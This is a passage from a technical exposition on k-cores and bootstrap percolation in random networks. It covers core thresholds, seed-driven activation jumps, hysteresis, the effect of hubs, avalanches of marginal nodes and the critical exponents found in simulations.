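The theorem of Pittel, Spencer and Wormald answers both questions for every fixed k of 3 or more. With probability approaching 1 as N grows, the network has no k-core when c is below c_k, and when c is above c_k it has a k-core whose size differs from MN by a vanishing share of N. The theorem also shows that if a network gains links one at a time, then with probability approaching 1 its k-core never holds a share of the nodes between any small fixed fraction and almost the full birth size. So one added link takes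 the 3-core from nothing to about 0.27N nodes.

The tree argument suggests this result but proves only an upper bound on the core's size. It gives the share of nodes that survive any fixed number of rounds, and since every core node survives all rounds, the core cannot be larger than the limit of these shares. It could be smaller, because nodes may survive a thousand rounds and be pruned later. A long chain with k = 2 is an extreme case. Almost all of its nodes are far from either end, so their surroundings look like those in an endless chain, where every node keeps two neighbours and none is pruned. But a real chain has ends, and pruning works inwards from them until no nodes remain.

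Dhara, Pandey and Schulman (2026), in *Cascade Surviving Cores via Local Limits*, identify when this failure occurs for any process that deletes nodes according to their surroundings within a fixed distance. If the surroundings of a random node approach a limiting pattern as the network grows, the tree calculation always gives an upper bound on the core's size. It gives the true size if and only if the share of nodes deleted after round R tends to zero as R grows, which is not the case for long chains.

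Pittel and colleagues saw no way to close the gap above the threshold with trees, so they analysed the pruning itself. At each step, their version picks a random node with fewer than k links and deletes those links. They showed that they only had to track the number of nodes with each degree below k and the number of remaining links, because all networks compatible with these numbers are equally likely. Differential equations describe how the numbers change on average, and most of the proof is spent bounding deviations from these averages near the end of the pruning. Riordan later made the tree argument rigorous. He found a property of a node's surroundings that is almost as common as survival on the infinite tree. Each node with this property is the root of a small tree in which every inner node has at least k neighbours and every outermost node also has the property. Together, these trees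 form a set in which every node has at least k neighbours, so the whole set belongs to the k-core.

*A simple solution to the k-core problem* (Janson and Luczak, 2005) gives a much shorter proof that needs little more than the law of large numbers. The proof splits each link into two halves, one at each node. A node is light if it has fewer than k halves left. Each step deletes a half at a light node together with its partner, which is equally likely to be any other remaining half. The partner can therefore be chosen by giving every half an independent random lifetime and taking the next one to expire.

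Let q be the probability that a lifetime has not yet ended. Since two halves go each time, the number remaining is cNq². Nodes with at least k halves lose them only through the lifetimes, so in an Erdős–Rényi network the number of halves attached to such nodes is cNq · P(Poisson(cq) ≥ k − 1). The rest belong to light nodes:

L = cNq [q − P(Poisson(cq) ≥ k − 1)]

Pruning starts at q = 1 and stops when L reaches zero, at the largest q that satisfies q = P(Poisson(cq) ≥ k − 1), which is the equation for Y. The method also works for networks with other prescribed degrees.

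### How much the threshold varies between networks

The formula for L gives the average course of the pruning, and a finite network deviates from it. If c is slightly below c_k, L falls to a minimum above zero, then rises again, and pruning continues until nothing is left. This minimum is proportional to N(c_k − c), while the random deviations of L are of order √N. When c is within order 1/√N of c_k, these deviations therefore determine whether a core remains.

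Janson and Luczak (2008) showed in *Asymptotic normality of the k-core in random graphs* that if a network gains random links one by one, the number of links at which the first k-core appears has a bell-shaped distribution around c_kN/2. For k = 3, its standard deviation is about 0.87√N links, or 1.75/√N in the mean degree. With a million nodes, the first 3-core appears at about 1,675,500 links, give or take 900. With 1,000 nodes, the standard deviation of the critical mean degree is about 0.055, so in most such networks the 3-core first appears at a mean degree between 3.24 and 3.46.

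These figures are for networks with a fixed number of links. If only the probability of each link is fixed, the number of links is also random, and the standard deviation rises to about 3.1/√N.

In each network the core still appears when a single link is added. Averaging over many networks of the same size turns this jump into a smooth rise, which could be mistaken for a gradual transition. Lee and colleagues measured the share of simulated networks that had a 3-core at each mean degree. The curves for different network sizes N coincided when they plotted mean degree as the distance from a size-dependent threshold, in units of 1/√N. They placed that threshold where the tangent at the steepest part of the curve meets zero. It approached 3.3509 from below, with the gap shrinking as about N^(−0.49). A bell-shaped spread in the mean degree at which cores appear produces such a shift by itself,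 because the tangent meets zero to the left of the curve's midpoint. The shift therefore need not mean that small networks form cores at lower mean degrees on average.

The size of the core also varies, and well above the threshold its deviations are of order √N and follow a bell curve. Anastos, Erde and colleagues (2025), in *A short proof of a central limit theorem*, explain this by the fact that redrawing any one link affects only the small clusters of pruned nodes near its ends. For k = 3, their proof requires a mean degree above about 6.02, well above the threshold of 3.351. They expect the argument to work down to the threshold but know of no simple proof, so between the two values the result depends on Janson and Luczak's longer calculation.

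At the threshold, the deviations grow to order N^(3/4). For a million nodes, that is tens of thousands of nodes, compared with a thousand for √N. Janson and Luczak attribute the scatter to timing. Among networks with the same number of links, the core appeared at different times, and a new core grows very fast. When the core first appears, its size varies much less between networks, by less than order N^(3/4), but their paper left open whether this variation is of order √N.

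## Activation from a small set of seeds

In an Erdős–Rényi network with mean degree 5, where every node except the seeds needs three active neighbours to activate, about 20 per cent of nodes end up active if 13 per cent are seeds, but about 79 per cent do if 14 per cent are seeds. The k-core calculation started with every node present, so it used the largest solution of an equation. Here most nodes start inactive, so the smallest solution is the correct one.

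### The seed equation

As before, Z is the probability that a random link leads to a node that is a seed or has at least r active neighbours besides the node at the near end. Baxter and colleagues combine seeds with damage: a node survives the damage with probability p, a surviving node is a seed with probability f, and damaged nodes never activate. With the same threshold r for all nodes except the seeds, the activation equation then becomes

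Z = pf + p(1 − f) Σ_d [dP(d)/c] Σ_{i≥r} C(d − 1, i) Z^i (1 − Z)^(d−1−i)

The active share S of all nodes follows from the same expression with P(d) in place of dP(d)/c and d in place of d − 1, because a node picked at random can receive support through all its links. In an Erdős–Rényi network the two expressions coincide, so S = Z. Without damage,

Z = f + (1 − f) · P(Poisson(cZ) ≥ r)

Each round of the spread corresponds to inserting the current value of Z into the right-hand side, starting from Z = 0. With c = 5, r = 3 and f = 0.10, Z goes from 0 to 0.100, 0.113 and 0.118, and settles at 0.121. Since Z only rises, it stops at the smallest solution, even if there are larger ones.

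In *Bootstrap percolation on the random graph G(n,p)*, Janson, Łuczak and colleagues (2010) prove that the active share of a large Erdős–Rényi network approaches this smallest solution, except exactly at the jump. They credit the discovery of the jump to Scalia-Tomba, who studied an equivalent process as an epidemic.

### How the outcome jumps

The table gives the solutions for c = 5 and r = 3 without damage.

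| Seeds | Final active share | Activated by spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| 8.7% | 10.0% | 1.3% |
| 11.4% | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| 13.0% | 19.9% | 6.9% |
| 13.6% | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| 13.66% (critical) | 26.2% | 12.6% |
| 13.7% | 78.5% | 64.8% |
| 15.0% | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| 20.0% | 82.2% | 62.2% |

When seeds make up less than 5 per cent of nodes, they activate almost no others, because few nodes have three seeds among their neighbours. Close to the critical value, raising the seed share from 13.0 to 13.6 per cent adds more than four percentage points to the active share, and raising it from 13.6 to 13.7 per cent adds more than fifty.

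Solving the equation for f explains the gap in the middle of the table:

f = 1 − (1 − Z) / P(Poisson(5Z) ≤ 2)

As Z increases from zero, f rises to 0.1366 at Z = 0.262, falls to 0.052 at Z = 0.634, and then rises again to 1. Adding seeds can never reduce the number of active nodes, so Z cannot follow the section where f falls. Instead, Z jumps from 0.262 to 0.784, where f is again 0.1366. In the two-curve picture used for the k-core, the jump occurs when the lowest crossing disappears, whereas damage to a k-core removes the highest crossing.

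The number of seeds needed to trigger the jump differs slightly between networks. Janson and colleagues prove that this critical number varies by an amount of order √N, with a bell-shaped distribution. For c = 5 and r = 3, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.38√N, so in a network of a million nodes the jump comes at about 136,600 seeds, give or take 400.

The giant active component appears much earlier and without a jump. According to the corrected equations in *Insights into bootstrap percolation*, this happens when about 6.3 per cent of the nodes are seeds and 6.8 per cent are active. Just above this point, the component grows in proportion to the added seeds. Baxter and colleagues point out that the total active share shows no trace of this transition, because existing active clusters merely join up. Detecting it therefore requires knowing how the active nodes are linked.

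### Damage can remove the jump

The jump needs enough links. For r = 3, the maximum and minimum of f as a function of Z satisfy

c = 1 + x + 2/x + 2/x²

where x = cZ. The right-hand side is smallest at x = 2, where it equals 4.5. With a mean degree below 4.5, f has no maximum, and the active share grows continuously with the seeds. Janson and colleagues give the corresponding limits for other thresholds: 3 for r = 2 and about 5.9 for r = 4. With a mean degree of 5, there is therefore a jump for r = 2, from 5 to 95 per cent active at only 2.4 per cent seeds, but none for r = 4.

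Random damage lowers the mean degree among the surviving nodes from c to cp, so enough damage removes the jump. The next table shows this for the network with c = 5 and r = 3. Active shares are fractions of the surviving nodes.

| Surviving fraction p | Mean degree among survivors | Seeds at the jump | Active before | Active after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 13.7% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 15.4% | 31% | 70% |
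| 0.92 | 4.60 | 16.8% | 36% | 61% |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 17.9% | 44% | 44% |

Damage delays the jump and shrinks it from both sides until it disappears at p = 0.9. Baxter and colleagues call this endpoint the special critical point and place it at 0.893 for the same network, slightly below the exact value. The active share still has an infinite slope there. Its distance from its critical value shrinks as the cube root of the shortfall in seeds, which is a steeper approach than the square root before a jump. With slightly more damage, the slope is finite but may remain very large, and in a finite network this rise would be hard to tell from a jump.

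In their diagram of seeds against damage, one line marks the appearance of the giant active component and another marks the jump. With c = 5, no giant component of any kind exists when the surviving fraction of nodes, p, is below 0.2, even if all survivors are seeds. From p = 0.2 upwards, the giant active component appears at a seed fraction that falls as p increases. The line for the jump begins at p = 0.9 and always lies at a higher seed fraction. This line never reaches zero because nothing in this network activates without seeds.

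### Why the way back differs

So far, active nodes have stayed active. Suppose instead that a share f of nodes are always active, and every other node is active only while at least three of its neighbours are. If only the always-active nodes are active at the start, no node ever loses an active neighbour, so none switches off and the outcome is the same as in the first table. If all nodes start active, nodes can switch off but never back on, so the process becomes pruning with k = 3.

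With c = 5 and no permanently active nodes, a network that starts inactive stays inactive, while one that starts fully active keeps its 3-core, about 85 per cent of all nodes. With 10 per cent of nodes permanently active, the final active share is 12 per cent if the other nodes start inactive and 87 per cent if they start active. In *Heterogeneous-k-core versus Bootstrap Percolation on Complex Networks*, Baxter's group describes these outcomes as two branches of one hysteresis loop. If f rises slowly from 0 to 1, the active share follows the lower branch and jumps when f reaches about 13.7 per cent. If f then falls back to 0, the share follows the upper branch and stays high.

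The equations for the branches differ by one neighbour because survivors can support one another. A node at the end of a link needs r other active neighbours to switch on, but only r − 1 to stay on. Without seeds, the activation equation for r therefore matches the k-core equation for k = r + 1. For r = 2, Janson and colleagues find that this equation has a non-zero solution once the mean degree reaches 3.3509, where the 3-core first appears. Activation does not reach that solution because it starts at zero, which is also a solution.

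The upper branch can also jump, but only in sparser networks. For a threshold of three, this happens at mean degrees between 3 and 3.351. At a mean degree of 3.2, the active share drops abruptly from 24 to 5 per cent when the permanently active share falls below 4.7 per cent. Above 3.351 the 3-core survives without any permanently active nodes, and below 3 the active share shrinks continuously. Since the jump during activation requires a mean degree above 4.5, no Erdős–Rényi network with this threshold jumps in both directions. A dense network that has become fully active will therefore stay active after the seeds are no longer held active.

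### Fewer seeds in denser networks

With a fixed mean degree, the critical number of seeds is a fixed share of the network. If the mean degree grows with the network, that share falls towards zero. Janson and colleagues give the critical number as

a_c = (1 − 1/r) · N · [(r − 1)!/c^r]^(1/(r−1))

For r = 2 this is N/(2c²). In a network of a million nodes with mean degree 100, about 50 seeds are enough, or 0.005 per cent of the nodes. The formula gives about 940 seeds for r = 3 and 2,900 for r = 4.

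The derivation processes active nodes one at a time. Each processed node gives a mark to all its neighbours, and an inactive node with r marks becomes active and joins the queue. The spread ends when the queue is empty. For r = 2, after t nodes have had their turn, an inactive node has two marks with probability of about (ct/N)²/2. With a seeds, the number of nodes still in the queue is therefore about

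a + c²t²/(2N) − t

At first, nodes leave the queue faster than new activations join it. The queue is shortest at t = N/c², when it holds a − N/(2c²) nodes, so a must exceed N/(2c²) for the spread to continue. In the example, this minimum comes after 100 nodes have been processed. By then the spread has activated about 50 nodes, so the other 50 must be seeds.

Below the critical number of seeds, spreading activates few additional nodes. Forty seeds lead to about 55 active nodes, and just under 50 seeds lead to at most about 100. Above the critical number, nearly all of the million nodes activate. If seeds are added one at a time, a single additional seed triggers this jump. Chance matters more here than in the sparse case. The critical number has a standard deviation of about seven seeds, so one network may need 43 and another 57.

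These results apply when c is large but well below N^(1−1/r), which is 1,000 in the example with r = 2. When c is far above that value, any two seeds activate the whole network. At a mean degree of only 5, the formula N/(2c²) gives 2.0 per cent of the nodes, compared with the exact 2.4 per cent. Turova and Vallier (2015) show in *Bootstrap percolation on a graph with random and local connections* that, for r = 2 and sufficiently dense networks, the formula also holds if a ring of fixed links joins every node to two neighbours in addition to its random links. When the number of seeds is close to the critical number, the extra links can still determine whether activation spreads widely.

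Careful selection can reduce the number of seeds further. Feige, Krivelevich and Reichman (2016), in *Contagious Sets in Random Graphs*, prove that for r = 2 the smallest set that activates the whole network has order N/(c² log c) nodes, smaller than the random requirement by a factor of order log c. Their algorithm uses the neighbours of active nodes. Each of these needs only one more active neighbour, so a single seed in a connected cluster of them activates the whole cluster. The practical saving is less clear, because the proof guarantees a set of at most 13N/(c² log₂ c) nodes, which is below the random requirement of N/(2c²) only if the mean degree exceeds 67 million. At densities of order √(N/log N), two well-chosen seeds are enough, although a random pair would probably fail. *Thresholds for contagious sets in random graphs* (2016) shows that, for general r, there is a sharp threshold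 density at which r well-chosen seeds become enough, and that below it no set of r seeds activates more than about log N nodes. On arbitrary networks, even finding a set close to the smallest is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

### How hubs remove the threshold

The critical number of seeds depends strongly on a few exceptional nodes. *Generalized threshold-based epidemics in random graphs* (2016) finds that when thresholds are random, links have unequal influence or nodes have unequal degrees, the extremes of these distributions can make a network vulnerable to very small sets of seeds.

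The effect is strongest when P(d) falls off as d^(−γ) with γ between 2 and 3. Baxter and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite size, any positive seed fraction then activates a finite share of the network, for every threshold r and any level of damage short of complete destruction. To see why, suppose Z is small. A node with about 1/Z links has about one active neighbour on average, so it has a fair chance of having r. A random link leads to a node of at least that degree with probability proportional to Z^(γ−2). For γ = 2.5 and Z = 0.0001, Z^(γ−2) is 0.01, a hundred times Z. Such a small Z therefore cannot solve the equation, and activity keeps growing. In an Erdős–Rényi network, the corresponding term is proportional to Z^r, which is far smaller than Z.

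A finite network still has a critical number of seeds, but as the network grows, that number becomes a vanishing share of the nodes. Amini and Fountoulakis (2011), in *Bootstrap percolation in power-law random graphs*, prove that if the largest degrees are of order N^(1/(γ−1)), the critical number is of order N^((γ−2)/(γ−1)) for every r. For γ = 2.5 the exponent is one third, which suggests about 100 seeds in a network of a million nodes and 1,000 in a network of a billion, ignoring constant factors. Far fewer seeds than the critical number will almost certainly activate no other node, while far more will activate at least a fixed share of the network.

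The critical number follows from the degree of the largest hubs, which is around 10,000 in the network of a million nodes. A hub therefore has on average one neighbour among 100 random seeds, and some hubs have r such neighbours and activate. Hubs are densely linked with one another, so the activity spreads among them and then to nodes of lower degree. If the largest degree is only about 1,000, the critical number rises to roughly 180 for r = 2 and 320 for r = 3, again up to constant factors. If the seeds are chosen among the hubs, any number of seeds that grows with the network, however slowly, is enough.

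*Bootstrap percolation and the geometry of complex networks* (2014) proves that a vanishing share of seeds also suffices in a power-law network with an underlying geometry. *Bootstrap percolation in inhomogeneous random graphs* (2014) determines the share of nodes that end up active in a broad class of random networks. When γ is above 3, the seed threshold is again a fixed share of the nodes. Between 3 and 4, heavy tails still affect how the giant active component grows. Its size increases as the power 1/(γ − 3) of the seeds added beyond the point where it first appears, so growth is slow and quadratic at γ = 3.5.

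All of this assumes that a hub needs no more active neighbours to activate than any other node. If nodes respond to the fraction of their neighbours that are active, a hub with 10,000 links may need thousands of active neighbours, and it blocks the spread instead of carrying it.

### Mixed thresholds and several jumps

Real populations rarely share one threshold. In a mixed population, some nodes may activate well before the rest and then act as seeds for them. Suppose that 20 per cent of the nodes in an Erdős–Rényi network need one active neighbour and the other 80 per cent need three. With only a handful of seeds, the active share satisfies

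S = 0.2 · P(Poisson(cS) ≥ 1) + 0.8 · P(Poisson(cS) ≥ 3)

At c = 5, the nodes that need one active neighbour begin to form a giant component among themselves, and a single seed in that component activates all of it. As c increases further, the active share grows continuously to about 9 per cent. At c ≈ 5.54 it jumps to 90 per cent, because enough of the other nodes now have three active neighbours.

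*Competing contagion processes* (2017) describes this sequence of a continuous transition and a jump in a model that varies the probability of transmission along each link. The sequence occurs when the nodes with the higher threshold need more than two contacts. If they need exactly two, there is a single transition, either continuous or abrupt. In the simple equation above, with the 3 replaced by 2, the transition is abrupt when fewer than half the nodes need only one contact. Kook, Choi and Min also find the double transition in *Double transitions and hysteresis in heterogeneous contagion processes* (2021), along with hysteresis that they attribute to active nodes in a densely connected core.

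The active share can jump twice when nodes have two different thresholds. Parisi and Sellitto (2014), in *The large connectivity limit of bootstrap percolation*, study pruning with two thresholds on random networks in which every node has the same large number of neighbours. In one of their cases, restated in terms of activation, half the nodes activate when 30 per cent of their neighbours are active, and the other half when 80 per cent are. When the seed fraction reaches 30 per cent, all the low-threshold nodes activate at once, and the active share jumps from 30 to 65 per cent. It then grows with the seed fraction until it reaches 80 per cent, at 60 per cent seeds, and the remaining nodes activate together.

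That calculation assumes infinitely many neighbours. With about 100 neighbours per node, the earlier jump becomes a smooth rise if fewer than about 16 per cent of the nodes have the lower threshold. The jump ends at a cusp with the same cube-root behaviour as the special point in the diagram of seeds and damage. If the two thresholds are close enough, only one jump remains.

Equal thresholds can also give two jumps if the network consists of separate communities. *Multiple Hybrid Phase Transition* (2014) uses one seed equation per community and couples the equations through the links between communities. In one example, two communities of equal size have mean internal degrees of 10 and 7. Nodes have on average half a link to the other community, and every node except the seeds needs five active neighbours. At about 15 per cent seeds, the active share in the denser community jumps from 22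 to 97 per cent. In the sparser one it rises only from 16 to 18 per cent, because so few links connect the two. The sparser community jumps later, from about 40 to 74 per cent, at nearly 22 per cent seeds. There is a single jump when both communities have a mean internal degree of 12, and none when both have 6.5.

A dense core and a sparse periphery can have a similar effect when each node's threshold is a fraction of its neighbours. In *Core-periphery structure induces double phase transitions in information cascades*, Nie, Shu and colleagues (2026) simulate networks of 100,000 nodes and 500,000 links in which a node activates once 18 per cent of its neighbours are active. The spread starts from one seed in the periphery. A fifth of the links run between core and periphery, and the researchers vary how many of the rest are within the core and how many are within the periphery.

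In one set of simulations, the core contains 5 per cent of the nodes. If more than about 85 per cent of the divided links lie in the core, the periphery is too sparse for a large cascade. As that share falls below 85 per cent, activity spreads through more of the periphery while the core stays inactive. At about 76 per cent, the core activates as well, and the total number of active nodes jumps. The active core then activates peripheral nodes that the earlier spread could not reach. At this share, a core node has about 140 links and needs around 26 active neighbours to activate, whereas a peripheral node has about three links and usually needs only one. When the core contains 40 per cent of the nodes, each core node has fewer links, the core activates together with the periphery, and the two transitions merge into one jump.

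## Why the jump comes with growing avalanches

Removing one random node from the 3-core of an Erdős–Rényi network with mean degree 5 brings down fewer than one other core node on average if the network is otherwise undamaged. If random damage has left only 68 per cent of the nodes, the removal brings down about ten others, and at 67.1 per cent about 39. At 67.02 per cent the whole core collapses. The avalanches grow because core nodes with only three core neighbours, which fall if they lose one, form larger and larger clusters. The jump comes exactly where such a cluster would become giant.

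### Clusters of marginal nodes

A core node with exactly k neighbours in the core is marginal, meaning that pruning removes it if it loses any of them. Its other k − 1 core neighbours then each lose a neighbour, and those that are marginal are removed too. Goltsev and colleagues call this the domino principle. Removing one node from a cluster of linked marginal nodes therefore removes the whole cluster. The core nodes around the cluster have at least one core neighbour to spare, so they survive losing one, unless they border the cluster in several places, which is rare in a tree-like network. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that an avalanche that doesn't destroy the core usually removes one such cluster and few other nodes.

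In activation, a marginal node is an inactive node with exactly r − 1 active neighbours. Suppose r = 3 and ten inactive nodes form a chain, each with two active neighbours outside it. If another neighbour of the first node becomes active, that node activates, then the second, and so on until all ten are active.

### The branching ratio reaches one at the jump

Let P_core(k) be the share of core nodes with exactly k neighbours in the core, and z the mean degree inside the core. A random link inside the core leads to a marginal node with probability kP_core(k)/z. If that node falls, it passes the loss on through its k − 1 other links. The average number of further removals that one removal directly causes, the branching ratio B, is therefore

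B = k(k − 1)P_core(k)/z

With B below 1, avalanches die out. The marginal clusters are about to become giant when B = 1, that is, when

k(k − 1)P_core(k) = z

This is also the condition for the jump. In an Erdős–Rényi network, the number of core neighbours of a core node follows a Poisson distribution with mean x, restricted to values of k or more. Hence P_core(k) = e^(−x)x^k/(k! M), where M is the core's share of all nodes. A share Y² of the links lies inside the core, so z = cY²/M = x²/(cM). Inserting both gives

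B = c e^(−x) x^(k−2)/(k − 2)!

This is the slope of the S-shaped curve c · P(Poisson(x) ≥ k − 1) from the k-core calculation. At the upper crossing, the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, so its slope is less than 1. The slope is exactly 1 where the curve only touches the diagonal. Goltsev and colleagues prove the same for any degree distribution with a finite average number of second neighbours.

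The table follows the 3-core of the network with mean degree 5 as random damage increases.

| Surviving fraction p | Core nodes with exactly three neighbours | Mean degree in the core | Branching ratio B | Other nodes lost per core node deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 18% | 5.29 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 24% | 4.85 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 4.41 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.70 | 47% | 3.90 | 0.73 | 5.2 |
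| 0.68 | 53% | 3.75 | 0.84 | 10 |
| 0.671 | 58% | 3.63 | 0.96 | 39 |
| 0.6702 (critical) | 60% | 3.59 | 1 | no finite average |

Damage removes core nodes and takes spare neighbours from those that remain, so more and more of them become marginal.

In an Erdős–Rényi network, the spread of activation never depends on links between two nodes that stay inactive, so those links remain as random as they were at the start. If a share m of all nodes is marginal, the marginal nodes therefore form an Erdős–Rényi network with mean degree cm. Its giant component appears at cm = 1, so the jump comes when marginal nodes make up 1/c of the whole network. With c = 5 and r = 3, the marginal share is 9 per cent when seeds make up 10 per cent of nodes, 16 per cent when they make up 13 per cent, and 20 per cent, or 1/c, at the critical seed fraction of 13.66 per cent.

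### The square-root law

For k = 3, the earlier formula c = x/[1 − e^(−x)(1 + x)] has its minimum, 3.351, at x = 1.793. Close to its minimum, a smooth curve looks like a parabola, and here

c − 3.351 ≈ 0.413(x − 1.793)²

Solving for x and taking the larger solution gives x ≈ 1.793 + 1.556√(c − 3.351). The core's share of the nodes changes in proportion to x over such a short distance, so

M ≈ 0.268 + 0.416√(c − 3.351)

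At c = 3.4, this gives 36.0 per cent, compared with an exact value of 36.8 per cent.

In activation, the seed fraction f as a function of Z has a maximum instead of a minimum, and the correct solution is the smaller one. For c = 5 and r = 3, the same expansion gives

S ≈ 0.262 − 0.806√(0.1366 − f)

With 13 per cent seeds, the formula gives 19.7 per cent active nodes, and the exact value is 19.9 per cent.

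The law holds only on the side of each jump where the large cascade has not yet happened. This is above the critical mean degree or surviving fraction for pruning, and below the critical seed fraction for activation. Below the pruning threshold there is no core, so there are no marginal nodes, and Goltsev and colleagues stress that critical effects are absent there. A network that gains links therefore shows no growing core avalanches before its first core appears. After the jump in activation, marginal nodes still exist, but in the example they make up only 13 per cent of the network, and one further seed activates about two other nodes.

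The expansion holds only if the curve is smooth and has a non-zero second derivative where it touches the diagonal. At the special critical point, where the damage is just enough to remove the jump, the second derivative is also zero, so Baxter and colleagues find a cube root there.

### How large the avalanches become

A random core node has on average kP_core(k) marginal neighbours. If the node disappears, each of these neighbours falls, causing B further removals on average, then B², and so on. The sum 1 + B + B² + … equals 1/(1 − B), so the average number of other nodes lost is

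A = kP_core(k)/(1 − B)

Since B is the slope of a smooth curve, 1 − B shrinks in proportion to the distance between x and the touching point, which is proportional to √(c − c_k). The average avalanche size A therefore grows as 1/√(c − c_k). For the 3-core, A is about 2.6/√(c − 3.351) close to the threshold, so it doubles each time c − 3.351 shrinks to a quarter of its value.

In ordinary percolation, the average cluster grows as one over the distance to the threshold itself. Growth is weaker here because the branching ratio B approaches 1 only close to the threshold. In the table, B is only 0.73 when 70 per cent of the nodes survive, even though losing another 3 per cent of the original nodes would destroy the core.

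The same law applies to adding seeds. In the network with c = 5 and r = 3, turning one random inactive node into a seed activates about four others when 13.0 per cent of nodes are seeds, and 17 when 13.6 per cent are.

These averages hide a very uneven distribution. To see its form at B = 1, we can process an avalanche one node at a time and keep a list of the nodes still due for removal. Each step takes one node off the list and adds, on average, one new node. The length of the list then performs a random walk without drift, and the avalanche ends when it first reaches zero. The probability that such a walk is at zero after s steps falls as s^(−1/2). In only about one of s such cases has it not been there before, so the probability of an avalanche of s nodes falls as

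s^(−1/2) · (1/s) = s^(−3/2)

For k = 3, each of the two other neighbours of a marginal node is marginal with probability 1/2 at the jump. A removal therefore causes no further removals with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Of the avalanches that begin with a marginal node, about 11 per cent remove at least 100 nodes and about 1.1 per cent remove at least 10,000. These percentages fall so slowly with size that the average avalanche size is infinite.

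Before the jump, the power law holds only up to a cut-off, beyond which the probabilities fall exponentially. For k = 3, the cut-off is about 1/(1 − B)² nodes, which is 40 when 68 per cent of the nodes survive and 510 when 67.1 per cent do. It grows as one over the distance from the jump, much faster than the average cluster size. The clusters also become long. According to the formula of Goltsev and colleagues, the average distance between two members of a cluster is 1/(1 − B) links, or about 6 and 23 links respectively.

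The exponent depends on whether one samples nodes or counts clusters. The probability that a random marginal node belongs to a cluster of size s falls as s^(−3/2). The number of clusters of size s falls faster, as s^(−5/2), because a random node is more likely to belong to a given large cluster than to a given small one. Papers that report 3/2 and papers that report 5/2 may therefore describe the same clusters.

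Hubs hardly affect the power law. Goltsev and colleagues find the exponent 3/2 for k-cores in all networks with degree distribution P(d) proportional to d^(−γ) and γ above 3, whereas in ordinary percolation the exponent changes once γ falls below 4. A marginal node has exactly k links inside the core, so it cannot act as a hub within the core.

### What the simulations measured

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on Erdős–Rényi networks of up to 25.6 million nodes. They pruned each network to its 3-core, removed one random core node and counted the removals that followed. Near the threshold, some avalanches destroyed the whole core. These formed a separate group at the far end of the size distribution, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis of finite avalanches. They obtained the exponents by rescaling the curves for different network sizes until the curves coincided.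 A test with k = 5 gave the same exponents within the errors.

They compared the results with their group's earlier measurements on interdependent networks. In that model, every node in one network has a partner in another, and both fail as soon as either is disconnected from the giant component of its own network. In the table below, Δ is the distance of the mean degree from its critical value.

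| Quantity | Law | 3-core | Interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome minus its value at the jump | Δ^β | β = 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |
| Variance of the outcome between networks, times N | Δ^(−γ_m) | γ_m = 0.97 ± 0.01 | 1.05 ± 0.05 |
| Average finite avalanche | Δ^(−γ_a) | γ_a = 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |
| Probability of an avalanche of size s | s^(−τ) | τ = 1.50 ± 0.01 | 1.50 ± 0.01 |
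| Cut-off of the avalanche sizes | Δ^(−1/σ) | σ = 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| Distance at which network size affects the outcome | N^(−1/ν_m) | ν_m = 2.06 ± 0.05 | 2.10 ± 0.02 |
| Distance at which network size affects avalanches | N^(−1/ν_a) | ν_a = 2.00 ± 0.01 | 1.85 ± 0.02 |

The exponents β, γ_a, τ and σ agree with the calculation above, even though the theory describes infinite trees and the simulated networks are finite and contain loops.

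### Why there are two sets of exponents

In ordinary percolation, a single exponent γ describes both the average size of finite clusters and the fluctuations of the giant component. Here the average avalanche grows as about Δ^(−1/2), but the variance of the core's size grows as about Δ^(−1). Lee and colleagues therefore use one set of exponents for the outcome and another for avalanches, linked by the relation

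γ_a = 1 − β

The relation follows from counting the nodes lost. If random damage removes 1 per cent of the surviving nodes, it directly removes 1 per cent of the core, and each of those core nodes takes an average of A others with it. The core therefore shrinks by about 1 + A per cent. The average avalanche size is thus essentially the slope of the outcome curve, and the slope of Δ^β is proportional to Δ^(β−1). With β = 1/2, the average avalanche grows as the inverse square root of Δ. At the special critical point, where β = 1/3, it should grow as Δ^(−2/3).

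The variance involves differences between networks. Janson and Luczak showed that the threshold varies between networks by an amount of order 1/√N. At the same mean degree, a network with a slightly higher threshold has a core that is smaller by the shift in the threshold times the slope of the curve. Squaring this difference gives a variance proportional to the square of the slope, or Δ^(−1), which matches the measured 0.97.

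This argument also weakens one piece of evidence for a deeper theory. Lee and colleagues report that their outcome exponents marginally satisfy ν_m = 2β + γ_m, a relation known from continuous transitions. But if the variance comes from shifts of order 1/√N, then γ_m = 2(1 − β) and ν_m = 2, so the relation holds for any β. The corresponding relation for avalanches, σν_a = τ, clearly fails, since the measured values of its two sides are 2.0 and 1.5.

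The same shifts may explain an apparent conflict between two estimates of the largest finite avalanche. Goltsev and colleagues estimate that the largest marginal cluster at the threshold has order N^(2/3) nodes, while the simulations gave a cut-off of order N^(1/2). For 25.6 million nodes, these are roughly 87,000 and 5,000, up to constant factors. The simulations held the mean degree at the critical value for an infinite network, so a typical network was about 1/√N away from its own threshold. The cut-off scales as the inverse of this distance, so it has order √N.

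### From a critical avalanche to a full collapse

The marginal clusters explain why avalanches grow, but not why the whole core collapses. At the jump, two in five core nodes still have at least one more neighbour than they need, and a cluster of N^(2/3) nodes makes up a fraction of the network that shrinks towards zero as N grows. In *Universal mechanism for hybrid percolation transitions*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2016) attribute the full collapse to nodes that the avalanche weakens without removing. A node with k + 1 core neighbours survives the loss of one but becomes marginal. In a tree, the avalanche would never return to that node, but a finite network has long loops, so a large enough avalanche returns to many of the nodes it weakened earlier and removes them.

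By a rough estimate, an avalanche runs through the core once it has removed about N^(2/3) nodes. An avalanche that has removed s nodes has also weakened on the order of s others, so each new removal reaches a weakened node with a probability of order s/N. This raises the branching ratio, the average number of removals that each removal causes, above 1 by about s/N. An avalanche of s nodes typically lasts about √s rounds, so the excess matters once √s · s/N is about 1, or s is about N^(2/3). In ordinary percolation, a single contact is enough, so there are no weakened nodes to raise the ratio above 1.

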